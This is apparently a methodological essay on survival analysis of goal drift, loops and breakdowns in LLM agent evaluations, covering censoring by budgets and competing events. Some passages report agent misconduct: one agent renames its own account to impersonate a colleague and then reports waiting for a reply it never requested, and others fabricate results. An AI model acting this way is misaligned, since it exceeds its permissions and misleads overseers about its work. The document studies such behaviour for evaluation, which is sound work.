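The most direct way to tell drift from breakdown is to restate the goal in a copy of the run, leaving the original undisturbed, and see whether the agent can do the next part of the task. An agent that has drifted should be able to, unlike one that has broken down. The check requires access to the live agent, so it can't be used on old logs, and a reminder can also repair some breakdowns. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 300 histories from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and deleted the record of its latest tool call. The model then repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. An agent stuck for this reason may well recover when someone tells it where it is in the task.

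It therefore also helps to ask whether the agent's actions serve any other goal. Buying high-emission stocks quarter after quarter serves profit, but requesting the same file 30 times has no purpose, even if a reminder would end it. If the two checks disagree, I would give more weight to the second because it considers what the agent did rather than what it might have done.

The last thing to check is whether the drift or the breakdown came first. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. If the drift criterion covers actions outside the agent's permissions, this run drifted when the agent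 renamed the account, and the later waiting doesn't change how the run is recorded. If the criterion covers only the goal itself, renaming the account was a bad way of pursuing that goal, and the run ended in a breakdown. When drift and breakdown happen at the same step, the study needs a rule for which one to record. Recording drift seems sensible if the off-goal action caused the crash.

Failing at a task is neither drift nor breakdown. Zhao and colleagues marked the point in each failed run after which the agent never recovered from its decisive error. In 24% of the runs, the agent mostly spent the remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 steps. Such an agent is still working on its goal, so it stays in the risk set. Of the fabrication, 84% began at or after the point of no recovery. If fabricating a result counts as drift, an analyst who had already coded these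 runs as breakdowns from that point would miss most of these drifts.

### When repetition becomes a loop

*DeLoop* counts a loop as soon as an agent repeats any earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. By this rule, 29.0% of Qwen3-8B's runs on one set of tasks contained a loop when the model could see its full history, and 57.3% did when it worked from summaries.

A single repeated call is not enough evidence that a run has broken down. Across six models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in just over half of its looping runs. The training method in *DeLoop* relies on runs recovering, since it pairs each repeated call with the first later action that breaks the loop.

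Other rules are stricter. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* requires the same tool and arguments for three or more consecutive turns, and found this in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, considers an agent stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. The requirement that the results match is worth keeping, because an agent checking on a long computation may have good reason to repeat a call while the output changes. These rules would miss an agent that rewords its complaint every turn, such as the one waiting for Alex Turner. Catching such an agent takes a separate rule, perhaps a limit on steps without new information or any change in the environment.

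The record also needs to include the cause of any loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces endless loops to the interaction between an agent's logic, the framework it runs on and the rules for ending a run. A loop is a competing event if the faulty code ships with the agent, because users will meet the same loop. If the fault is in the test equipment, the loop belongs with the outside failures.

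### A meltdown detector and its blind spot

*Beyond pass@1* tries to detect breakdowns automatically. Khanal and colleagues gave ten open-source models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three repeats and two versions of the surrounding software, which produced 23,392 episodes. They define a meltdown as a change from coherent work, even if it is wrong, to incoherent behaviour such as looping, self-contradiction or inventing tool results.

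Their detector looks at the names of the tools in the last five calls and computes the entropy, a measure of how varied they are:

$$H(t) = -\sum_i p_t(i)\,\log_2 p_t(i),$$

where $p_t(i)$ is the share of those calls that went to tool $i$. A meltdown begins at the first step where the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. On the longest tasks, the detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's episodes and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. No other model exceeded 4% at any task length.

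The formula can be tried on a few short sequences.

| Last five tool calls | Entropy in bits | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| read, read, read, read, read | 0 | No |
| read, write, read, write, read | 0.97 | No |
| search, read, write, search, read | 1.52 | No |
| list, read, write, run, read | 1.92 | Yes |

The detector can't flag the simplest kind of loop, because an agent that repeats the same call forever has an entropy of zero. With a window of five calls, the threshold in effect requires at least four different tools. The last row meets it, but a competent programmer would also list a directory, read a file, edit it, run the tests and read the file again.

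This casts doubt on the "meltdown paradox" reported by Khanal and colleagues, in which the two models with the best partial-credit scores on the longest tasks also melt down most often. They suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. Another possible explanation is that strong models use more tools and the detector counts this as a meltdown. Only hand-labelled episodes could show which explanation is right. The paper describes a plan to label 50, but its table of precision and recall is empty, and the detector's thresholds come from 1,590 short episodes without such labels. The 19% is therefore best read as a rate of varied tool use that includes an unknown share of real meltdowns.

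Khanal and colleagues have a separate rule for loops, which aborts an episode if the model calls the same tool with the same arguments three times within six steps. They also cap input at 120,000 tokens per episode, partly to catch stuck models. A survival analysis of their data would need to code the loop abort as a competing event and the token cap as censoring with a flag, as in the table of endings.

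### An answer that no agent produced

Some runs end because of something other than the agent or the experimenter, such as the model provider's content filter. Wang and colleagues found such cases by accident in Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs in which human annotators had named the agent responsible for each failure. In 26 of the 58 runs described as hand-crafted (45%), the filter ended the run by rejecting a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of those 26, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25.

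The finding is solid because it comes from a text search of all the raw logs. The rest of the study relies on labels by a language model, with no human check on agreement. The 45% covers only failed runs in one part of one collection, so it should not be read as a crash rate for agents in general. The search found no such crash in the other 126 runs.

A drift study should record these runs as ending at the rejected request and should not count their final answers as completions or as drift. It is less clear whether to treat the rejection as censoring. The filter belongs to an outside company, but it reacts to the text of the run, so an agent that moves into strange material may trigger it more often. Coding the rejection as a competing event is safer if users will face the same filter. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluations should report runs ended by the surrounding software separately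 and keep them in the denominator. Survival analysis can do this because each such run stays in the risk set until the step at which it ended.

### Rerunning crashed runs

Evaluators often restart a crashed run until one finishes. This seems more careful than discarding it, but for a single task it gives the same answer on average. Each finished run is a draw from the runs that don't crash, so the expected drift rate is

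$$P(\text{drift} \mid \text{no breakdown}) = \frac{P(\text{drift})}{1 - P(\text{breakdown})}.$$

In the invented data this is 0.40/0.65, or 62%, the same figure as when we excluded the seven breakdowns. Getting 20 finished runs would take about 31 attempts. The extra attempts make the 62% estimate more precise, but it still doesn't measure how often a run drifts.

With several tasks, rerunning crashed runs can distort the overall drift rate more than dropping them. Suppose task A never crashes and drifts in 2 of 10 runs, while task B crashes in 5 of 10 runs and drifts in 4 of the other 5. The overall drift rate is 6 of 20, or 30%. Dropping the crashed runs gives 6 of 15, or 40%. Rerunning task B until it has 10 finished runs gives it 8 drifts on average, which raises the overall rate to 50%.

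If each run stops at its first drift, rerunning those interrupted by outages overstates the drift rate, even when the outages are random. Runs that stay on their goal last longer, so outages are more likely to interrupt them. For example, with a 2% chance of drift and a 1% chance of an outage at each step, 64% of runs would drift within 50 steps if there were no outages, but rerunning interrupted runs raises the measured rate to about 70%. Keeping the interrupted runs in the data as censored avoids this bias.

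Large studies often drop runs. Of the 5,040 runs that Zhao and colleagues planned, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure problems. They then kept only 89 of the 240 tasks so they could compare all their systems on the same ones. The kept tasks were missing 4% of their runs, and the others were missing 35%. If runs had been lost at random, even the 89 tasks with the fewest losses would have been missing about 14%, so the losses were concentrated in particular tasks. Those tasks may be harder to run, or the public logs that supplied 71% of the data may have covered them poorly. The kept tasks suit a study of how failures unfold, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how often failures occur.

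Rules for excluding invalid runs can also remove breakdowns. One of Arjmandi's rules excludes a run if the software rejects more than a quarter of the entries that any part of the agent tries to write. Four of his first eight runs failed his validity checks, and each exposed a real defect in the system. But rejections also depend partly on the model. A small model had 55% to 71% of its entries rejected until Arjmandi added worked examples to its instructions. In a comparison of models, the one-quarter limit would remove the weaker model's worst runs.

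### What published evaluations record

Bouke's audit suggests that few evaluations could supply the codes in the table above. He examined 102 agent-safety evaluations published from January 2025 to September 2026. Of these, 79 merged running out of budget with failure, 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget, and 58 did not code safe stops. Together, the evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time. Only 26 released records of individual steps, six of them in part, and none released everything needed to estimate the hazards of all the competing endings.

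A study of reasoning effort with 840 runs came closest. It separated exhausted budgets from failures and logged both blocked and successful violations, but had no code for stopping. *Inherited Goal Drift*, the second of the trading studies, is among the 26. Under Bouke's rules, someone could relabel its logs and estimate a hazard of violations from them, although the study doesn't separate budget stops from failures.

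These counts are less certain than they look. A second reader recoded a sample of 30 evaluations without seeing the first reader's answers. The two agreed on the unit of an attempt in only half of them. They agreed 73% to 77% of the time on whether an evaluation distinguished blocked attempts, whether it distinguished exhausted budgets, and whether it released its logs. Kappa for these three questions, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.31 and 0.47. A third pass over 50 evaluations settled 550 answers, 231 of which matched the answers of both earlier readers. The other 52 evaluations had only one reader.

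Bouke also reports how much the counts would change if he read the ambiguous answers the other way. The count of 79 could rise to 90, but this range doesn't account for evaluations that drew the distinction without saying so. He chose the audit questions to fit his own model, and he stopped searching after two rounds of queries found nothing new, so the counts describe his collection and not the whole field. The conclusion that no evaluation released everything is more robust because it holds however the ambiguous answers are read.

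### A minimum record for drift studies

Bouke proposes a record with one row per attempt. He is concerned with agents that exceed their authorised scope, so the record needs a few changes for a study of goal drift.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Run, task, model and settings, with a group label for runs that share a starting history |
| Attempt number | 1 for the first execution; a rerun gets 2, and the first record stays |
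| Clock | What counts as a step, and when the assigned goal takes effect |
| Limits | Step cap and token cap, and whether the agent knew them |
| Step | Its number and the tokens used |
| Opportunity | Whether the agent could have departed from its goal at this step |
| Goal score | The score or the grader's flag, or "not scored" |
| Blocked action | Any off-goal action that the environment refused |
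| Stop attempt | Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the software allowed it |
| Monitor | Absent, watching, or ended the run here |
| Ending | One code from the table of endings, with the cause as the log shows it |
| Afterwards | Any return to the goal, detection or later stop |
| Source | Location of the raw log |

The largest change concerns blocked actions. In Bouke's model, an attempt that the environment blocks doesn't end the process, because nothing has escaped. In a drift study, a blocked attempt would usually count as the event, because an agent that orders a forbidden stock and receives an error message has departed from its goal as much as one whose order goes through.

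The fields for opportunity and unscored steps deal with cases like the trading quarters that offered no investments.

Two people should code the endings of at least a sample of runs and report how often they agree, particularly on whether a run broke down or drifted. Zhao and colleagues reached encouraging kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 on their main labels, but the annotators reviewed drafts written by a language model, which may have made their answers more alike.

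These records take little storage. The 20 invented runs contain 445 steps up to their first events or budget stops, and an analyst could rebuild the whole table from 445 rows.

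## Runs stopped by a step or token budget

The budget stopped five of the 20 invented runs, two after 30 steps without an event and three after 50. A good estimate should use that information without requiring a guess about what would have happened next. The standard method is the product-limit estimate from Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958).

### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

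The method estimates the chance of getting through each step from the runs in the risk set at that step, and then multiplies these chances together. If $n_j$ runs are in the risk set at step $j$ and $d_j$ of them have an event there, the estimate is

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{j \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

The fraction $d_j/n_j$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the hazard. If each of $n$ runs has the same chance $h$ of an event at a step, the likelihood of $d$ events is proportional to $h^d(1-h)^{n-d}$, which peaks at $h = d/n$. A run that the budget stops at step 30 contributes a factor of $1-h$ for each of its first 30 steps and none for later steps.

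Here drift and breakdown both count as events, so the result is event-free survival. (An analyst could censor the breakdowns to get a curve for drift alone, but that curve answers a different question, which the next section takes up.)

| Step | Risk set | What happens | Fraction continuing | Event-free survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 breakdowns | 16/20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 drifts | 12/16 | 0.60 |
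| 20 | 12 | 3 breakdowns | 9/12 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 9 | 3 drifts | 6/9 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 6 | 2 token stops | 6/6 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 4 | 1 drift | 3/4 | 0.225 |
| 50 | 3 | 3 step-limit stops | 3/3 | 0.225 |

The two token stops leave the estimate at 0.30 but reduce the risk set from six runs to four. The drift at step 40 therefore lowers the curve by 7.5 points, although one run is only 5% of the original 20. In effect, each run starts with a weight of 1/20, and the weight of the two stopped runs is split equally among the four that remain, so each of those counts as 1.5 runs. Three of the four reach step 50, so the estimate is the same as if 1.5 of the two stopped runs had reached it too.

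If an event and a budget stop fall on the same step, Kaplan and Meier count the event first, so a run stopped at step 30 still belongs to the risk set for step 30. This is right if the run completed that step. But a token cap can cut a run off partway through a step, before anyone can score the action, and then the run should count as observed only to step 29. For example, in the tests of coding agents in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026), a response that overran the cap ended the run, and the software never evaluated that response.

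### Simpler treatments and their errors

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival to step 50 is 22.5%. Counting the five budget stops as failures gives 0%, because every run then counts as a failure. Dropping them also gives 0%, because the other 15 runs all had an event. Counting all five as survivors to step 50 gives 25%, but this assumes the two token-capped runs would have had no event in 20 steps that nobody observed.

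The 25% is close to the right answer only because few runs stopped early. In an example from Kaplan and Meier, an experimenter tests 100 items for two years and another 1,000 items for one year. In the smaller group, 30 items survive the first year and 15 survive the second. In the larger group, 250 are still working when observation ends. Dropping those 250 leaves 15 two-year survivors among 850 items, or 1.8%. The product-limit estimate uses both groups for the first year (280 of 1,100 survive) and the smaller group for the second (15 of 30), which gives 12.7%.

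Counting stopped runs as failures, or dropping them, can give a success rate that is far off for real agents, as the experiment by Nabi and colleagues shows. In its main comparison, the model Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted 136 program repairs four times each under every condition. With a hidden cap of 1,532 tokens, it succeeded in 53.5% of the 544 runs, and the cap stopped all the others. With only a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, it succeeded in 73.5%. Since the agent could not see either limit, the runs should have gone much the same way up to the lower one. So about 43% of the runs that the cap stopped (20 points out of 46.5) would have succeeded with more tokens. Counting all the stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 53.5%, and dropping them gives 100%.

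If every run has the same step cap and nothing else interrupts it, the Kaplan-Meier estimate at each step equals the fraction of runs still event-free. This holds in the marshmallow experiments of Bogdanov and colleagues, where observation of every agent ends at the same final step. The estimate differs from that fraction only when runs are cut off at different steps.

### Greenwood's formula and the interval

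With 20 runs, 22.5% is a rough figure. Its usual standard error comes from a formula that Major Greenwood derived for actuarial tables in the 1920s:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}(t) = \hat S(t)\sqrt{\sum_{j \le t} \frac{d_j}{n_j(n_j - d_j)}}.$$

Each term under the root is the approximate variance of the logarithm of one factor in the product. These variances add, and multiplying the root of their sum by $\hat S(t)$ converts it back to the probability scale. For the invented data, the five terms are 0.0125, 0.0208, 0.0278, 0.0556 and 0.0833, which sum to 0.2. The standard error is $0.225 \times \sqrt{0.2} = 0.101$.

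The drift at step 40 contributes the largest term, more than 40% of the total, because only four runs were left when it happened. Kaplan and Meier also convert the variance into an effective sample size, the number of fully observed runs that would give the same precision. Here it is about 17, so the two early stops reduce precision about as much as losing three runs would.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.42. With about half as many runs, the lower end would fall below zero, which is impossible for a probability. Analysts therefore often compute the interval for $\log(-\log \hat S)$, which can take any value, and convert the ends back. The standard error on that scale is $\sqrt{0.2}/|\log 0.225| = 0.30$, and the interval becomes 0.07 to 0.44. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses the same transformation for agents under attack, where time is the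 number of attack strategies tried before the first success.

Greenwood's formula also treats the runs as independent. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* applies it to 19,200 trajectories, but these come from 3,200 trials with six agents each, and in one condition the agents see what the others have done. If one agent's early claim encourages the others to claim early, six trajectories carry less information than six separate runs, and the intervals are too narrow. Resampling whole trials avoids this problem, and the paper uses that method for another statistic.

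### What the estimate assumes about stopped runs

The remaining runs can represent the stopped ones only if, at every step, the stopped runs have the same future risk as the runs that continue. Statisticians then call the censoring independent, or non-informative. Censoring is informative if knowing that a run stopped helps predict what it would have done next.

A fixed step cap meets the assumption of independent censoring when time is measured in steps, but caps that differ between tasks may not. If hard tasks get 100 steps and easy ones 50, every run observed after step 50 is on a hard task, and a pooled curve would apply the hard tasks' risk to the easy tasks as well. *Doubly robust estimator of risk in the presence of censoring* describes the same problem in clinical trials, where censoring is independent only among patients with the same starting characteristics. Estimating a separate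 curve for each group of tasks solves this, although the curve for the easy tasks then ends at step 50.

Token caps are harder to defend than step caps. Nabi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that runs on the same task can differ thirtyfold in token use. Some of that difference comes from the length of each step, so a token cap stops wordy runs at earlier steps than terse ones. If wordy runs drift more often, perhaps because a confused agent writes more, the cap removes the riskier runs early and the estimated survival curve is too high. The curve is too low if wordy runs drift less often, perhaps because a careful agent keeps rereading its instructions.

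*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) states the assumption formally for agents. Given the task, the step at which the outcome becomes settled must be independent of the step at which the outside limit falls. They write that fixed step budgets and fixed compute budgets both satisfy this, but the claim seems too broad for compute budgets. They measure time in steps, and the step at which a fixed compute budget runs out depends on how much compute the agent used at each earlier step.

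Event times alone cannot show whether censoring is independent of drift. Kaplan and Meier point out that a model with independent censoring can always reproduce the observed times of events and losses, as can many models without it. Other information from the log can help. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* advises investigators to find out what predicts a patient's loss from the study, and then to check whether it also predicts the event. For an agent with a token cap, the obvious predictor to check is the number of tokens per step early in the run. If runs that used many tokens per step in their first ten steps also drift sooner while still under the cap, the censoring is probably informative.

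### Handling a token cap

The simplest remedy is to measure time in the same unit as the budget. On a token clock, a cap of 100,000 tokens stops every run at the same time, just as a step cap does on a step clock. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* does this, measuring time in output tokens and capping output. The clock has to count the same tokens as the cap. Nabi and colleagues counted each call's whole context as well as its new text toward their limit, so a clock of output tokens would not have matched it. Their software also blocked any call that might exceed the limit, so runs stopped somewhat below it, by an amount that depended on the length of the conversation.

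Measuring time in tokens instead of steps also changes the question, from whether the agent is still on its goal after 50 steps to whether it is after 100,000 tokens. And it doesn't solve the problem when a study caps both steps and tokens. If we put the 20 invented runs on a token clock, the two token stops are no longer a problem, but the three runs that reached step 50 now stop at different token counts, and the one that used the fewest tokens stops first. It is better to choose one kind of cap in advance and set the other so high that no run reaches it.

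A second remedy keeps the step clock and weights the remaining runs so that they represent the stopped ones more accurately. Each run gets a weight equal to one over its probability of having escaped the cap so far. If $p_{ik}$ is the chance that the cap stops run $i$ at step $k$, given that the run has lasted that long and given its record up to then, its weight at step $t$ is

$$W_i(t) = \prod_{k < t} \frac{1}{1 - p_{ik}}.$$

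The weights of the runs then replace the counts $d_j$ and $n_j$ in the Kaplan-Meier formula. The chances $p_{ik}$ can be estimated with a logistic regression on all the steps of all the runs. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* uses this method for patients.

Suppose that 60 runs are event-free at step 30, half of them wordy and half terse. The token cap would stop all the wordy runs at this point, but the evaluator has lifted it for one run in three, chosen at random. So 10 wordy runs continue along with the 30 terse ones. By step 50, six of the 10 wordy runs and six of the 30 terse ones have had an event. The ordinary estimate for these 20 steps is 28/40, or 70%. With a weight of 3 for each wordy run, it is

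$$\frac{3 \times 4 + 24}{3 \times 10 + 30} = \frac{36}{60} = 60\%,$$

which is what we would expect if all 60 runs had continued.

The correction works because the two kinds of run get different weights. *Informative Censoring*, a paper on deaths from COVID-19 in hospital, illustrates the method with 100 patients. Twenty of them are still in hospital on day 30, so each of the 20 counts for five. If every patient had the same weight, it would cancel out of the fraction and leave the ordinary estimate unchanged. The patients still in hospital are also likely to be sicker than those sent home, so the weights must account for health.

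Without the random exemptions, no wordy run would get past step 30, and no weight could make terse runs represent the wordy ones. A strict token cap violates positivity, the requirement that every kind of run has some chance of continuing, for any run that has reached the cap. If the chance is tiny but not zero, a few runs get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* lists extreme weights among the method's dangers, along with a wrong model for the weights and unmeasured causes of censoring. Evaluators of agents have an advantage over doctors because they control the censoring. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* uses this control to choose how many outputs to sample for each prompt. In a drift study, exempting a random share of runs from the token cap would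 let evaluators know the weights exactly.

If the data can't support weights, an evaluator can report bounds on survival. In the invented data, if both token-capped runs had failed by step 50, three of 20 runs would have survived, or 15%. If both had survived, the total would be five of 20, or 25%. These bounds need no assumption about the stopped runs, but a mild assumption narrows them. The other four runs had a 1 in 4 chance of an event between steps 30 and 50. If the chance for the stopped runs was between half and twice that, survival at step 50 is between 20% and 24%.

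The bounds leave out sampling error, which is the bigger problem in a sample this small. Applying the log-log interval to each bound widens the range to 4%–45%, only slightly wider than the ordinary estimate's interval of 7%–44%. More runs would shrink the sampling error but not the gap between the bounds. With 2,000 runs in the same proportions, the ordinary interval would be about 21%–25%, while the bounds would still be 15% and 25%. If a cap stops many runs, the bounds are too wide to be much use. The capped runs of Nabi and colleagues, for example, would support only the conclusion that between 53.5% and 100% would succeed with more tokens.

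### Runs that somebody decided to stop

Experimenters also stop runs by hand. They may do so to save money when an agent is getting nowhere, or to move on when it is doing well. Raghu and colleagues exclude such stops from their assumption when they are made because the run seems likely to fail.

An experimenter who chooses which runs to stop can bias the survival estimate in either direction, and the bias grows as they get better at predicting which runs will have an event. Suppose 20 runs are event-free at step 30 and eight of them would have an event by step 50, so the true survival over those steps is 60%. If the experimenter stops five of those eight runs at step 30, 15 runs remain with three events, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 80%. If they instead stop five runs that would not have had an event, 15 runs remain with eight events, and the estimate is 47%.

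Extending promising runs past their original limit has the same effect, because the runs observed at late steps are the ones that looked good. A rule written in advance doesn't make the censoring independent if it depends on the run's behaviour, but it does make weighting possible, provided that some runs that meet the rule continue anyway. Otherwise the run should get the code for a monitor's stop.

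### When the agent knows its budget

An agent that knows it has three steps left may rush, skip its checks or abandon a slow but faithful plan. Bouke explains that if the design fixes the limit, the estimates up to that limit are still valid, whether or not the agent knows about it. But they may be wrong for the same agent with a different budget.

For example, suppose an agent has a 1% hazard per step until the last five steps of its budget, when rushing raises it to 10%. With a budget of 50 steps, 38% of its runs are event-free at the end. With a budget of 100, 61% are event-free at step 50, because the agent hasn't started rushing yet. Reading the 100-step curve at step 50 would overestimate survival under the 50-step budget by 23 percentage points.

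The evidence on whether agents respond to a stated budget is mixed. Nabi and colleagues compared agents that were told their cap with agents under the same cap whose prompt contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The informed agents' success rate was 2.8 points lower, with a 95% interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Under a tighter cap, it was 4.2 points lower. A countdown after every turn made no clear difference either. The irrelevant sentence raised the success rate by 7.2 points compared with no added sentence, for reasons that are unclear. If the informed agents had been compared only with agents given no added sentence, disclosing the budget would have appeared to help by 4.4 points.

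These were short repairs by a compressed open model, with enough tokens for about two attempts, which left little room to plan. Agents with more room do seem to adapt to their budgets. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), agents that could see their remaining tool calls chose different strategies depending on whether they had many or few left. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trained agents on feedback about their total and remaining budgets, and they learned to adjust their use, even under budgets not seen in training. But Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five frontier agents to predict their remaining needs as they worked, and found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget.

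None of these experiments measured goal drift, so it is an open question whether a known deadline makes drift more likely. A drift study could test this by randomly giving some runs a budget of 50 steps and others 100, then comparing the two groups' drift curves up to step 50. If the agent ignores its budget, the curves should differ only by chance. Bouke proposes running such a comparison twice, once with the budget hidden and once with it disclosed. Given what Nabi and colleagues found, the hidden version should replace the disclosure with a neutral sentence.

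### Where the curve ends

Three of the invented runs are still event-free at step 50, when observation ends. After that, Kaplan and Meier say only that survival lies between zero and the last estimate, here 22.5%. Extending the curve as a flat line would mean assuming that these three runs never drift or break down, while dropping it to zero would mean assuming that they all do so immediately.

Extending the curve by formula is risky, as the repair experiment shows. Under the cap of about two attempts, 46.5% of runs were still unsolved. If the agent had kept solving them at the same rate, only 2% would have been unsolved after ten attempts, the maximum for any run. In the runs without the cap, 26.5% remained unsolved. The agent had solved the easy runs in its early attempts, and the capped data could not show how slowly it would solve the rest.

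The same mistake is less obvious with medians. The invented curve falls below 50% at step 20, so the median event-free time is 20 steps. If a curve never falls that far within the budget, it has no median. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* reports that 75.9% of its agents never took the early reward, but also gives a median time to taking it of about 14.8 steps. This can't be the median for all agents, because their curve stays above 75%. It also can't be the median for the agents that took the reward, because more than half of them did so at their first decision. It may be an average over separate groups of agents, with the final step used as the event time for agents that never took the reward.

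The last part of a curve can also be unreliable before the budget runs out, because few runs remain. Between steps 30 and 50, the estimate in the invented example rests on four runs and one drift. If that run had not drifted by step 50, the estimate there would be 30% instead of 22.5%. Printing the number of runs still at risk under the curve lets readers see where so few remain.

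## Crashes, loops and breakdowns as competing events

The Kaplan-Meier curve for the 20 invented runs gives a 22.5% chance of reaching step 50 without an event. The other 77.5% is the combined chance of drift and breakdown, which need different remedies. Separating the two requires one more calculation beyond the Kaplan-Meier method.

### A hazard for each kind of ending

The estimated cause-specific hazard of drift (the number of drifts divided by the size of the risk set) is zero at step 5 and 4/16 at step 10. The estimated hazard of breakdown at step 5 is 4/20. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes the process as a starting state with one exit for each kind of event, and the hazards as momentary forces that draw a patient out through one of the exits. For an agent, the starting state is "still working, and still on its goal".

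Estimating these hazards requires an assumption about the runs that the budget stopped, but none about the runs that broke down. The hazard of drift is defined only for runs that are still working, so it doesn't depend on what a crashed run would have done. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher, 2025) gives a short proof of this for two causes of death.

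The share of runs that drift depends on the hazard of breakdown as well as the hazard of drift, because some runs break down before they can drift. If the hazard of drift is 2% per step, 52% of runs drift within 50 steps when the hazard of breakdown is 1% per step, but only 28% do when it is 5%.

### The Aalen-Johansen estimator

The cumulative incidence of drift is the probability that a run has drifted by step $t$, with breakdowns free to end it first. To drift at step $j$, a run must get past step $j-1$ with no event of either kind and then drift, which has probability $S(j-1)\,h_{\text{drift}}(j)$. A run has only one first event, so these probabilities add up:

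$$F_{\text{drift}}(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} S(j-1)\,h_{\text{drift}}(j).$$

Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published the standard estimator in 1978, as part of a more general method for processes that move between several states. With two competing events, it amounts to replacing each quantity in the sum with its estimate:

$$\hat F_{\text{drift}}(t) = \sum_{j \le t} \hat S(j-1)\,\frac{d_j^{\text{drift}}}{n_j}.$$

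Here $\hat S$ is the Kaplan-Meier estimate of event-free survival, and $d_j^{\text{drift}}$ is the number of drifts at step $j$. The incidence of breakdown has the same formula with breakdowns in the numerator.

| Step | Event-free survival just before | Event hazard | Drift incidence | Breakdown incidence | Event-free survival after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 4/20 (breakdown) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
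| 10 | 0.80 | 4/16 (drift) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 3/12 (breakdown) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 3/9 (drift) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 1/4 (drift) | 0.425 | 0.35 | 0.225 |

At step 25, for example, 45% of runs are still event-free and a third of them drift, which adds 15 percentage points to the incidence of drift. By step 50, 42.5% of runs have drifted, 35% have broken down and 22.5% have done neither. The three percentages add up to 100% in every row because one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate of event-free survival equals the sum of the two incidences.

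The estimate is slightly above the simple count of 8 in 20, or 40%, because it redistributes the weight of the two runs stopped by the token cap to the four that continued, as the Kaplan-Meier estimate does. A run that breaks down can't drift later, so the estimate doesn't redistribute its weight. Each breakdown permanently adds 5 percentage points to the incidence of breakdown.

With only 20 runs, these estimates are imprecise. The cumulative-incidence version of Greenwood's formula gives a standard error of about 12 percentage points for the 42.5% estimate, so the 95% interval is roughly 20% to 65%. Instead of using the formula, Bouke recommends resampling whole runs, or whole groups of runs if they share a task.

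### What the simpler treatments estimate

Analysts often handle breakdowns in other ways. On the same 20 runs, their answers differ by up to 35 points.

| Treatment of the seven breakdowns | Drift by step 50 | What the figure estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Competing events (Aalen-Johansen) | 42.5% | The share of runs that drift, with breakdowns happening as they do |
| Censored (one minus Kaplan-Meier) | 62.5% | The share that would drift without breakdowns, if the broken-down runs had the same risk as the others |
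| Dropped from the data | 65.4% | The share that drift among runs that don't break down by step 50 |
| Counted as drifts | 77.5% | The share that either drift or break down |

Censoring the breakdowns is an easy mistake to make because it gives the right hazards. The error comes when the analyst multiplies the remaining fractions, $12/16 \times 6/9 \times 3/4 = 0.375$, and reads the other 62.5% as the share of runs that drift. This treats runs that broke down as if they could still drift, at the same rate as the runs that continue. The same calculation for breakdowns, with drifts censored, gives 40%. The two figures sum to 102.5%, which is impossible when each run can have only one first event.

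Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026), in *THE LOSS OR THE ARCHITECTURE?*, a comparison of machine-learning methods for competing risks, write that this treatment estimates risk in a world where the other causes don't exist, and so overstates the risk that matters. Beyersmann and colleagues see no reason to read it as a description of such a world. They are right that the calculation alone doesn't justify that reading, which also requires an assumption about the runs that broke down. But 62.5% is too high an estimate of how many runs actually drift, whatever one assumes about the runs that broke down.

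Dropping the seven runs gives $0.425/(1-0.35)$, or 65.4%. This is a valid estimate for runs that don't break down by step 50, but it makes the estimate for an early step depend on later breakdowns. If the study had ended at step 10, the analyst would have dropped four runs and found that 4 of 16 had drifted, or 25%. With the full data, the analyst drops seven, and the figure for step 10 becomes 4 of 13, or 31%, even though the first ten steps are the same.

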